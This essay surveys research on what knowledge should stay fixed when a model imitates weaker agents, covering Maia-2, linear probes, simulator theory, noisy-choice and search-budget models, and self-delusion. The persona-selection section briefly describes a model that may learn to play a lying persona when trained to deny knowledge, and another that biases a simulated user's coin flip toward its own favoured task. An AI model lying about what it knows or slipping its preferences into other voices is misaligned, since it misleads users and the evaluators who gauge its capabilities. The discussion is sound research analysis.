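# What should stay invariant when a model is conditioned to imitate weaker agents

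## Background: models that imitate agents of different strength

A model that predicts human behaviour has to predict people who differ in ability. Developers train one network on the games of beginners and masters, or on text by experts and by people who are mistaken, and the network can then imitate any of them. An extra input, such as a number for playing strength, a written instruction or a character description, determines whom it imitates. Conditioning means giving a model such an input, which changes its predictions but not its weights (the numbers learned in training). A condition is one setting of the input, such as "rated 1100" or "a pupil who has not learned fractions". The imitated agent is the player, pupil or character whose behaviour the model predicts.

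Suppose a model is playing White in a chess game, and it is White's turn with a black bishop attacking the white queen. When instructed to play as a 1000-rated player, the model pushes a pawn on the far side of the board and leaves the queen where it is. With the same position and weights, it moves the queen to safety when instructed to play as a 2000-rated player. What information about the attack did the model compute in each case?

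The model plainly used its knowledge of the rules at both ratings, since even the weak imitation's pawn push is a legal move. It is less clear whether the model represented the attack on the queen at the lower rating. That information may be missing from its internal calculations, or it may be present without influencing the move, and the move looks the same either way. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) study this question in Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at a given rating. They collected more than one million positions in which its choice changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating rises. They also give two practical reasons for the work. A teacher who uses a simulated pupil wants its mistakes to reflect what a real pupil knows, and an evaluator who judges a model by weak answers may underestimate what it can do under another condition.

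### What a rating measures

The numbers 1000 and 2000 are Elo ratings. Chess organisations compute them from the results of games, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score when the players meet, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For player A, rated Ra, against player B, rated Rb:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A's rating is 200 points higher, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 2000-rated player has an expected score of about 0.997 against a 1000-rated one.

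The formula does not measure knowledge. One player may stay at 1000 because she overlooks attacks on her pieces, and another because he has never studied endgames. A rating therefore specifies how often the imitated agent should lose, but not what it overlooks or doesn't know.

### How one predictor comes to imitate many people

These models are trained to predict what comes next, given the start of a game or a text. Ordinary text doesn't label the author's beliefs or ability, but a network that infers them predicts better, because a careless opening makes later careless moves more likely.

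In a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small language model on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. The encyclopedia has equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is an unsigned list of ten propositions by one author. Of the articles the trained model generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier applied to the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

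The network had extracted nearly all the information about an article's author that the text contained, assuming that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, that authors draw propositions at random, and that each proposition is one token. Under these assumptions, an A-type author is twice as likely as an O-type author to write any given A-proposition. One such proposition makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of an A-type author, and five in a row make them 32 to 1. The best possible guesser errs only when an O-type author draws all five propositions from one set. This occurs in one O-type article out of 16, so the guesser identifies the author type correctly in 47 articles out of 48, or 97.9%.

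A label or a prompt replaces this slow gathering of evidence. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Prompts do the same in large models. Andreas reports a test with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Models answered about 38% truthfully under a standard prompt, 58% under a prompt that introduced a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% under a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts about the questions, so the knowledge behind the correct answers under the professor prompt came from the weights, which were the same under the conspiracy prompt.

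### Reading a model's internal state

A neural network processes its input layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called its activations. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each layer takes in a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its own result to it. A last step converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next word or move.

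A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 16-layer transformer to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million online games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. For each square, Karvonen's probe multiplies the 512 numbers in the network's residual stream by a learned matrix to get 13 scores, one for "empty" and one for each kind of piece in each colour. In games not used to train the network or the probe, the best probe identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it could hardly have worked out the position from a list of moves by itself. The same procedure on a network with random weights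 reached 74.7%, so only the improvement over that figure is evidence that the network learned to represent the board.

A second probe sorted players into those below 1550 and those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The network had learned to estimate the players' strength from their moves.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model's internal state, but not that the information affects the output. Testing that requires changing the internal state. Karvonen deleted a piece from the network's internal representation of the board by subtracting the matching direction from the residual stream, and left the written game unchanged. The share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%. The network was therefore using the board representation that the probe had found,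 though the deletion also blurred the representation of some neighbouring pieces.

Karvonen changed the strength of play in a similar way. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. In games that started from boards set up with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the chess engine Stockfish at level 0 (roughly 1300 Elo) from 16.7% to 43.2%. Subtracting the difference instead lowered the win rate to 5.9%. More than 98% of moves stayed legal throughout, but Karvonen had limited the size of the intervention to keep them legal, so this figure doesn't show that knowledge of the rules survives a change of strength.

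Karvonen's probes also suggested that the network's representation of the board became accurate at layer 12, whereas its estimate of the player's skill was clearest at the final layer. He hypothesizes that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate affects its choice among those moves only near the end. If so, the network uses the same representation of the board for every player it imitates. The evidence is thin, because the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the layer where the network uses it.

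### Simulator theory

The usual vocabulary for such models comes from simulator theory, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022. Scott Alexander explained it plainly a few months later in Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*. Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern how every situation develops but have no goals. In the same way, the model's learned rule continues whatever situation the text describes. On this view, the model is not an agent with its own goal, a servant that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. The trained predictor is the simulator, and the things it simulates, including characters with aims and opinions, are simulacra. Alexander retells the story of a user who got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would reply and got a smart one. The first prompt had only called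 for the continuation of an ordinary text.

The theory applies to weak agents too, because a predictor's power sets an upper limit on the ability of the agents it can imitate but no lower limit. A better predictor should also be better at predicting blunders.

On this theory, all imitated agents share the same rule, much as all people are subject to the same laws of physics. The comparison does not hold for knowledge. A pupil's knowledge belongs to the pupil and not to the laws of physics, but most of what an imitated chemist knows has to come from the model's weights, because a two-line prompt cannot contain it. The weights do not change when the next prompt calls for a schoolchild, and the theory does not specify how much of the chemistry then stays active.

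Andreas argued that a language model as a whole has no beliefs, because its training text comes from people who disagree. In his account, beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". Yet in one of his examples, GPT-3 draws on world knowledge while imitating a mistaken character. World knowledge here means what a model has learned about rules, facts and the consequences of actions, whichever agent it is imitating. In the example, a character named Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt makes Pat a physicist, GPT-3 has Pat predict that they fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 has Pat predict that the ball lands first, then adds that this is incorrect because there is no air resistance in a vacuum. GPT-3 could therefore produce the right physics even when the prompt called for a wrong prediction.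 But the correction came in the narrator's voice, and we can't tell from the sample whether the knowledge was already active while the model was producing Pat's error.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, added that a model does not commit to one character. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps the answers consistent, so a user who asks for the final answer again may get a different object. They are more explicit than janus or Andreas about what the characters have in common, stating that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of everything it can simulate. But they deny that the simulator has beliefs. If a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup names France as champions, it is playing a well-informed person of 2018, and the outdated information is in the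 weights. Their distinction between information and belief is useful here because researchers can investigate what information the weights contain.

They also proposed a way to distinguish kinds of falsehood using only a model's outputs. Invented answers vary widely when the user regenerates them, whereas a falsehood stored in the weights comes back much the same each time. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one context, but it will change its story for listeners who know different things. The method does not work for the chess case, where a model that has lost track of an attack and one that is reliably imitating people who overlook such attacks could both leave the queen hanging every time.

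### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply these ideas to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They say that a model needs arithmetic to continue a worked sum and the rules of chess to continue a chess game. To continue a story, it also needs models of the people in it, which they call personas. They compare the model to an author, who knows things that the characters do not.

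In the persona selection model, the later training of an assistant is evidence about a character. The first stage of training leaves the model with a distribution over personas. Each further training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given that response and lowers the weight of the others, leaving a narrower distribution over versions of "the Assistant". Asking what the Assistant would do is therefore a good way to predict the system. This account implies that later training mostly selects from what the model has already learned. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports this for emotion, finding that emotion probes worked as well on models fresh from the first stage as on those with instruction training. But that finding compares two sets of weights and concerns only emotion, so it does not show whether facts stay encoded when one set of weights plays a novice.

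Two examples from Marks and colleagues apply directly to weak agents. In the first, a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, in which case the error belongs to the imitated agent, or may not have known better, in which case it belongs to the simulator. The printed sentence is the same either way. The line could also serve some other purpose, such as a coded message. The second example has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Both produce the same denial. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model still encodes the Olympic results while playing Bob, and whether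 they still have any effect.

### Models trained further by reinforcement

Simulator theory describes models trained only to predict. Developers of commercial language models then train them further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that responses with high scores become more likely. A network that learns chess by reinforcement alone, starting from random weights and using no human games, imitates nobody. It plays to win, and we can ask what it knows without specifying a character. One objection to simulator theory is that language models become more like this chess network as reinforcement takes up more of their training, until "one agent that can pretend" describes them better than "simulator". Shanahan and colleagues conceded that after such training the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down".

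If the model is a single agent that pretends to be weaker, it should keep its knowledge in every role, even when its answers don't show it. A simulator might also keep that knowledge, or it might reproduce the novice's ignorance in its internal computation as well as in its answers.

The simplest reply, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the trained model is still simulating, but reward has narrowed its repertoire to a single character, the helpful and harmless assistant. Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate many kinds of people, and adapting that ability is an easier way to satisfy later training than building an agent from nothing. They also observe that the model can still continue text as it did before the later training. When given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated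 the request as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's technical data.

Other results from Marks and colleagues fit the reply less well. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and a harmful one that it avoids, and let the model continue the user's text. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the favoured task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the same model before its assistant training gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations and do not claim to know which is right. The underlying model may have acquired its own preferences that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations that generally turn out the way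 the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, whichever character is speaking. They expect much larger amounts of reinforcement to leave more room for agency outside any persona.

The objection hardly applies to Maia-2, which is trained to match human moves, including mistakes. It matters a good deal for language models. If the Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes as another character, its knowledge may too. A simulated novice could then show too much knowledge even when the model accurately represents what novices know.

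## Which knowledge should stay fixed and which should vary

Whether a simulated novice shows too much knowledge depends on what should change with the novice's ability. A weak chess player chooses worse moves than a strong one, but both play on the same board under the same rules. The mathematics of decision-making separates the player from the board by treating a history as alternating actions, which the agent chooses, and observations, which it receives from the world.

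### The agent's factor and the world's factor

Let z stand for the agent's skill. The probability of each new step is a product of two factors, where the vertical bar means "given":

p(action, observation | history, z) = p(action | history, z) × p(observation | history, action)

The factor p(action | history, z) describes the agent, and p(observation | history, action) describes the world. Multiplying both factors across all steps gives the probability of the whole history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same split, with the agent's goal in place of its skill. Zhu usually leaves the goal out of the world's factor, assuming that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, but includes it when it carries information about the environment.

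Skill is missing from the world's factor for the same reason, and this gives the invariance:

p(observation | history, action, z) = p(observation | history, action)

Given the history and the action, the next observation does not depend on z. If White pushes a pawn and leaves the queen under attack, the resulting position is the same whether White is rated 1000 or 2000.

The equation compares the same action under two conditions. Weak and strong players can still reach different positions, because they choose different actions. If a 1000-rated player leaves the queen where it is 60% of the time and a 2000-rated player does so 2% of the time, a model predicting the next position before it knows the move should give the queen a 60% chance of still being on its square for the weaker player and a 2% chance for the stronger one. A test for invariance therefore has to specify the move.

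In a two-player game, what White observes next includes Black's reply, which depends on Black's skill. We can treat Black as a second agent with its own factor, so that only the movement of the pieces belongs to the world. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives its network both players' ratings. Varying the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of cases, and varying the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. Jiao and colleagues set the two ratings equal and changed them together. This doesn't affect facts about the board, but it affects a forecast of the result, because a weakened player may not lose more often against an equally weakened opponent.

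The equation fails if the agent knows something relevant that the history omits. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), an expert opens the box that they know contains a prize. The equation can also fail if the condition includes the outcome. Some systems are conditioned on a desired result and imitate the actions that preceded it in the training data, so a gambler's lucky bets look like good ones. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) removes information about the environment's randomness from the conditioning variable, so that the variable governs only the agent's actions. A chess rating carries less of this risk because it comes from earlier games.

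The rules of chess are the same at every rating, but a trained network may not treat them that way. Zhu points out that a network trained to predict the next token in a record of alternating observations and actions learns the world's factor and the agent's factor from a single objective. Games at every rating give evidence about the same rules, so a network that learned the rules separately for each rating would waste most of its data, but the objective doesn't rule this out. Zhu also warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the consequences of actions, particularly unfamiliar ones. Weak players reach positions that strong players rarely see, and a network may have learned the world's factor less well for some of these positions than for others.

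### Noisy choice

The agent's factor can take many forms, and each is a theory of what makes an agent weak. The most widely used is noisy choice, or Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent usually prefers better actions but picks among them with some randomness:

p(a) is proportional to exp(β × Q(a))

Q(a) is the value of action a, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses good actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that at β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity the agent always takes the best action.

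Suppose a player has three moves, and a strong engine estimates the expected score after each as 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. With β = 2, the exponentials are e^1.2, e^1.0 and e^0.4, or about 3.32, 2.72 and 1.49. They add up to 7.53, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. The same calculation with β = 20 gives a much stronger player:

| Move | Value | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 20 |
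|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

Noisy choice holds nearly everything fixed. The weak player has the same rules, the same position and even the same correct values as the strong player, but acts on them less reliably. If people played this way, a model could imitate a beginner by running the same computation it runs for a master and adding randomness at the end.

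Human errors do not fit this pattern, because weaker players have favourite moves of their own, including bad ones. If their errors were pure noise, the best move would be the most likely one for any β above zero, so the best guess about a beginner's next move would be the move of a strong player. Tang and colleagues' comparison of chess programs contradicts this. On games by players rated up to 1600, a network trained only on the games of 1100-rated players predicted 51.5% of the moves, and one trained on 1900-rated players predicted 48.5%. The strongest version they tested of Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, predicted 40.0%.

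Noisy choice also leaves out how hard a good move is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) makes this objection using a maze in which an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find, even though the best route is the same length. The formula contains only the true value of each action, so it cannot account for the difference. In chess, it gives an obvious recapture and a deep sacrifice the same probability if their values and the alternatives are the same.

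The noisy-choice model also fails to account for people repeating their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. The model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because under it past actions carry no information about future ones once we know the current situation and the goal.

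A chess example shows how badly a single β can fit. Suppose a player faces two types of danger equally often, and each time has three moves worth 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. The player always finds the best move against a nearby knight and always picks the worst one against a bishop at the far end of a long diagonal. Because the values are identical, the model must assign the same probabilities in both situations. If β can't be negative, the best fit is β = 0, which gives each move a probability of one third even though the player is completely predictable.

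To fix this, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies, which are complete rules for choosing an action in every situation. Policies that perform better on average start out more likely, and each observed action makes some policies more likely and others less. After observing someone take route A for four days, their model predicts route A again. It also predicted people's actions in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, far more accurately than the ordinary noisy-choice model did. It still assumes that people are near-optimal overall, so it may do poorly on very weak agents.

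### Shorter search

A player may also choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. Suppose move C in the example captures a pawn but lets the opponent win a knight in reply. A player who looks only at the position after the capture might value C at 0.65 instead of 0.20. With the other values unchanged and β = 20, this player chooses C about 71% of the time. The error is now systematic, and it disappears if the player looks one move further.

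Jacob and colleagues turn this into a statistical model. Each agent draws a budget from its own distribution, searches for that many steps and then chooses:

p(action | position, agent) = sum over budgets b of p(b | agent) × p(action | position, b)

Nobody observes the budgets, so the method infers them from the agent's actions. This is practical for searches that can stop at any step with a usable answer, because one long search also produces the answers that all the shorter ones would give.

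The first test of the method used five simulated agents in mazes, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The noisy-choice model found no significant difference between the five agents. Because the agents were built to search the way the method assumes, the test shows that the method can recover budgets when that assumption is true, but not that people search this way.

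The evidence from human chess is weaker. With players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves. A rival search model that varied players' reliance on first impressions, rather than how long they searched, predicted 43.77%, and a network without search predicted 42.06%. The inferred budgets are more informative than this small gain, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. Depth of search therefore depends partly on the situation, not only on the player's rating.

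This model holds the rules, the goal and the basic judgement of positions fixed. Jacob and colleagues trained one value function on about six million moves and used it for all groups. A rating changes how many continuations the player examines, and therefore the value the player gives a move, but not how the player judges the position at the end of each line. This assumption is probably too generous to beginners.

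Making a chess engine search less deeply causes it to lose more games, but does not by itself make it commit the mistakes a human beginner would. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, limited the engine Stockfish to search depths from 1 to 15 and compared its choices with moves by players rated 1100 to 1900. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version they plotted matched strong players better than weak ones.

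The two groups also disagree about whether search helps. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a small search to networks trained on human games lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, whereas Jacob and colleagues gained about 2 points. The design of the search probably explains the difference. Tang and colleagues note that search can improve the prediction of human moves if it is properly regularised, which here means keeping it close to the moves people tend to play.

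### Mistaken beliefs

An agent can choose carefully, search thoroughly and still go wrong because it is mistaken about the world. In chess, the en passant rule lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it. A beginner who doesn't know the rule may think such an advance is safe. The advance is sensible given that belief, but the opponent captures the pawn.

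Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model agents of this sort. Their agent chooses nearly optimally according to its internal model of what each action does, but that model may be wrong, and the real dynamics determine what happens. They give the example of people who underestimate inertia and expect thrown objects to move more as Aristotle's physics predicts than as Newton's does.

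Reddy and colleagues studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and inferred the players' beliefs about the controls from how they played. These inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Their system then used the beliefs to help players by working out where a player expected an input to take the craft and substituting the input that would actually take it there.

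In this model, the agent's goal and the real consequences of its actions stay fixed. The mistaken belief is part of p(action | history, z), because it affects what the agent chooses, but it is not part of p(observation | history, action). To imitate the beginner for a whole game, a predictor has to use the beginner's version of the rules to predict the pawn's advance and the real rules to predict which captures are possible afterwards.

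Beliefs are difficult to infer from behaviour. Reddy and colleagues found that several internal models usually explain the same actions equally well. If we watch someone perform only one task, we can explain anything they do by supposing that they expected every action to succeed. Reddy and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by observing several tasks and by assuming that people's beliefs are not too far from reality.

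An observer who assumes the wrong kind of weakness can misjudge what an agent values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted agent in a grid with one reward nearby and a better one further away. The agent takes the nearby reward because it cannot see the other, but an observer who assumes noisy choice concludes that the agent values the two about equally. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed such inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. People seem to distinguish between kinds of weakness when they watch others. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched 16 sequences of moves in a puzzle game and judged what the agent was trying to reach. A model that allowed for both mistaken plans and mistaken actions agreed best with their judgements (correlation 0.87).

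A real player may be careless, impatient and misinformed in the same game. Maia-2 learns the probability of each move from the position and the players' ratings, so it can reproduce all three kinds of error without labelling them or assuming a theory of what causes them.

### Sorting the cases

All three theories keep the real consequences of an action separate from the agent. They differ on whether the agent's evaluation changes with skill. Noisy choice holds the evaluation fixed, but the evidence about systematic errors suggests that it should vary. The table shows what stays fixed and what varies in chess when only the imitated agent's skill changes.

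| Item | Should it change with skill? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | No | They apply to every player |
| Current position | No | The moves played so far determine it |
| Consequences of a given move | No | They belong to the world's factor |
| Value under perfect play | No | It assumes best play by both sides, whoever is playing |
| Choice of move | Yes | It is the agent's factor |
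| Depth of search | Yes | Stronger players tend to examine more |
| The agent's own evaluation | Yes | It depends on the agent's search and beliefs |
| The agent's stated beliefs | Yes | A weaker agent may be wrong and say so |
| Predicted result of the game | Yes | It depends on how both sides will play on |

The value under perfect play and the predicted result are easy to confuse, since both are numbers for a position. Under perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. King, bishop and knight against a lone king is nearly always a win, but the technique is difficult enough that many beginners would fail to force checkmate before the fifty-move rule gives a draw. A good forecast should therefore be lower for two beginners than for two masters, while the value under perfect play is the same.

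In the three-move example, if strong players took over after the first move, the player's expected score would be the average of the three moves' values, weighted by the probability of each move. This is 0.48 at β = 2 and 0.59 at β = 20, so the forecast changes by about a tenth of a point even though the value of every move stays the same.

Maia-2 has a separate output for the game's result, which Tang and colleagues trained on how the recorded games ended. This output should change with the players' ratings, so a change in it doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of the position.

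Engine estimates fall between these two quantities. An estimate such as 0.60 cannot be the value under perfect play, which is always 1, ½ or 0. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg obtained win probabilities by looking up how often people in their data had won from positions with a given Stockfish score, so their numbers depend partly on who was playing. These numbers can still serve as a fixed yardstick if researchers use the same lookup table for every rating.

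### Rules that a server enforces and rules that a pupil believes

The table lists the rules of chess as fixed, although beginners sometimes misunderstand them. At a real board, a beginner might move a knight incorrectly or leave the king in check. Maia-2 was trained on games from Lichess, an online server that rejects illegal moves and makes the player choose again, so only legal moves enter the record.

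By rejecting illegal moves, the server removes one kind of weakness from the data. Suppose a beginner attempts an illegal move 10% of the time and, after each rejection, chooses again in the same way. Each legal move then appears in the record with its original probability divided by 0.9, and nothing shows that the player was confused. A model trained on such records should play legally at every rating. Its legal play does not show that it represents the beginners it imitates as knowing the rules, and it would mispredict beginners who play without a server.

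In algebra, nothing stops a pupil from writing a false step in an exercise book and carrying on from it. *MalruleLib* (2026) collects wrong rules that produce such steps, written as runnable programs. One of them adds numbers under a common root. A pupil who follows it works out √9 + √16 as √25 and writes 5, although the answer is 3 + 4 = 7. The pupil's rule and written answer should vary with the condition, but the fact that the sum is 7 should stay fixed. If the pupil then enters √9 + √16 in a calculator, the simulated calculator should show 7 however weak the pupil is.

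Knowing the correct method isn't enough to predict the answer of someone who uses a wrong one. In *MalruleLib*'s tests of reasoning with wrong rules, accuracy was below 5% for one faulty way of borrowing in subtraction and about 25% for a wrong rule about roots.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a simulated pupil with a misconception should apply it consistently wherever it is relevant, including in problems that look different but have the same structure. The pupil's mistakes and explanations should follow from what it supposedly knows. On other topics it should perform at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random errors.

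Some of the agent's knowledge should therefore also stay fixed. A pupil who has not learned fractions should still add whole numbers as well as before, and a model that gets worse at both has imitated a generally weaker pupil. To make this testable, Yuan and colleagues want developers to state which concepts and strategies the simulated pupil has, where its errors come from, and whether and how its knowledge changes during a lesson. A rating specifies none of this, so a model given only a rating imitates a typical player from the data.

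Their requirements also apply when the pupil learns. If a teacher explains square roots halfway through the lesson, the pupil's skill z changes at that point, and the pupil should start writing 7. The calculator's answer should be the same before and after the explanation.

### Facts in a story

In a chess record, the player's moves are clearly distinct from the resulting changes to the board. In a story, sentences describe both what characters do and what happens in the world, so the two are harder to separate. When a narrator describes an event and a character denies it, the event still happened, so the narrator's statement belongs to the world's factor and the denial to the character's.

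Andreas's example of Pat can serve as a test. Pat predicts that a bowling ball will land before a leaf in a vacuum chamber. We can keep that prediction word for word and change only the description of Pat, from a physicist having a bad day to a child who has never seen the experiment. In both versions, the narrator should then describe the two objects landing together, though Pat's explanation of the surprise can differ.

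The split holds less reliably in text than in chess, because people write the narration too. In Andreas's account, an author with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate and then produces the words. The world affects the text only through what the author believes and wants to convey. If the narrator is a confused or dishonest character, the narration also belongs to an agent's factor, and no sentence in the story directly reports what happened. A fantasy author may even change the laws of physics. The model should then keep fixed how objects fall in that story, which it has to infer from the text.

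Records of AI agents at work fit the factorisation better. When a language model runs a program, the output it receives comes from outside the model. Zhu notes that the order of the record matters. If each result came before the action that caused it, the model would learn to predict the result without knowing the action, and that prediction should change with the agent's skill.

### What the model represents and what it outputs

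The invariance equation constrains a model's probabilities, not the calculations that produce them. A piece of knowledge can therefore stay fixed in the model's outputs, in its internal representations, in both or in neither.

Maia-2 should output legal moves at every rating, because every move in its training data is legal. Its response to an attack on the queen should vary with the rating, since weak players often overlook the attack. The training data do not determine whether its internal representation of the attack should vary too. If 1000-rated players never noticed attacks from across the board, a network could predict their moves perfectly without detecting that the queen was in danger.

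Even so, the network probably represents the attack. Real 1000-rated players notice some attacks, so a network that detects them can better predict when the queen will move. Detecting the attack also helps the network forecast the result, because the opponent may notice it too. And the network uses the same weights for strong players, so it already has the means to detect the attack. Consistent with this, Jiao and colleagues' probes identified chess concepts with about 96% average accuracy at every rating, even though the chosen moves changed.

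Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on some knowledge that stays the same for every rating. Besides predicting the human move, the model has to list all the legal moves in the position. They included this task so that the network would learn objective knowledge about chess as well as human behaviour. The same output also predicts details of the human move, such as which piece moves and whether it gives check. Removing this output from a version trained on less data lowered move-prediction accuracy from 52.7% to 52.1%. The output therefore helped slightly, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the legal moves.

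To simulate a pupil with a misconception, a good simulator may need to represent two answers at once: 5 to predict what the pupil writes, and 7 to predict what the calculator shows. The belief that the answer is 5 should appear only when the model is conditioned to imitate such a pupil, while the fact that the answer is 7 should be available in every condition.

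## When conditioning on a weak agent changes the model's picture of the world

A simulated calculator should show 7 for every pupil because the sum the pupil enters fully determines the answer. In other settings, the history leaves out something that affects the result. Changing the condition can then change the model's predictions about the world as well as the agent, and in some of these cases it should.

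### Hidden information

Suppose a player looks at a card and decides whether to bet on it. The model sees the bet but not the card, which is good half the time. A strong player bets with probability 0.9 on a good card and 0.1 on a bad one. A weak player ignores the card and bets half the time. Once the player has bet, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the card is good:

p(good | bet, strong) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

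p(good | bet, weak) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The model should therefore predict a good card more confidently for the strong player before the player turns the card over. The next observation depends on skill even though the history and the action are the same, so the invariance fails, as it should. A model that gave the same probability for both players would be wrong about at least one of them.

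The rules of the card game are the same for both players. If we add the card to the history, the player's skill gives no further information about what the card will show. A researcher who finds that a forecast changes with skill should therefore check whether the agent had information that the model lacked.

Both players can see the whole chess position, but a network may not have worked out everything it implies. For a network that has not found the follow-up to a queen sacrifice, the move is much stronger evidence that the sacrifice works if a grandmaster plays it than if a beginner does. The network's forecast after the move can reasonably depend on the player's rating, although the position's value under perfect play does not.

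### When the model makes the bet itself

Suppose the model now chooses the bet while imitating the strong player, still without seeing the card. Strong players bet half the time overall, so the model bets with probability 0.5. Its choice is independent of the card, which is still good with probability 0.5. But in the training records, 90% of strong players' bets were on good cards. If the model treats its own bet like one of theirs, it predicts a good card with probability 0.9.

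Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. In their example, an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and which contains a frog. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge opens a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box it chose contains the prize, when the correct probability is one half.

Their explanation is causal. In the records, the card influences the bet, so the bet carries information about the card. When the model bets without seeing the card, that influence is gone. The model's action is an intervention, written do(bet), and it should leave beliefs about the card unchanged:

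p(good | bet) is proportional to p(good) × p(bet | good)

p(good | do(bet)) = p(good)

The first line gives 0.9 for the strong player and the second gives 0.5. Events after the bet are still ordinary evidence, so the model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

This restores the invariance for the model's own actions. After its own bet, the correct probability is 0.5 whichever player it imitates. A model conditioned on the weak player gets this right by accident, because it has learned that a weak player's bet is uninformative. The delusion grows with the skill of the imitated agent.

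Ortega and colleagues also simulated the error over many rounds. In each round, their expert chooses among five slot machines, picking the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. If the model counts its own choice as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other, by six (0.6/0.1). If the machine then fails to pay, those odds are divided by three (0.25/0.75). The odds still double overall, so the model becomes more confident in a machine that has just paid nothing.

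The deluded model settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. In one of those two, it chose that machine 19 times and collected five payouts. When the model ignored the evidence from its own choices, it tried more machines, and by the end of each of its three runs it was choosing the best one nearly every time.

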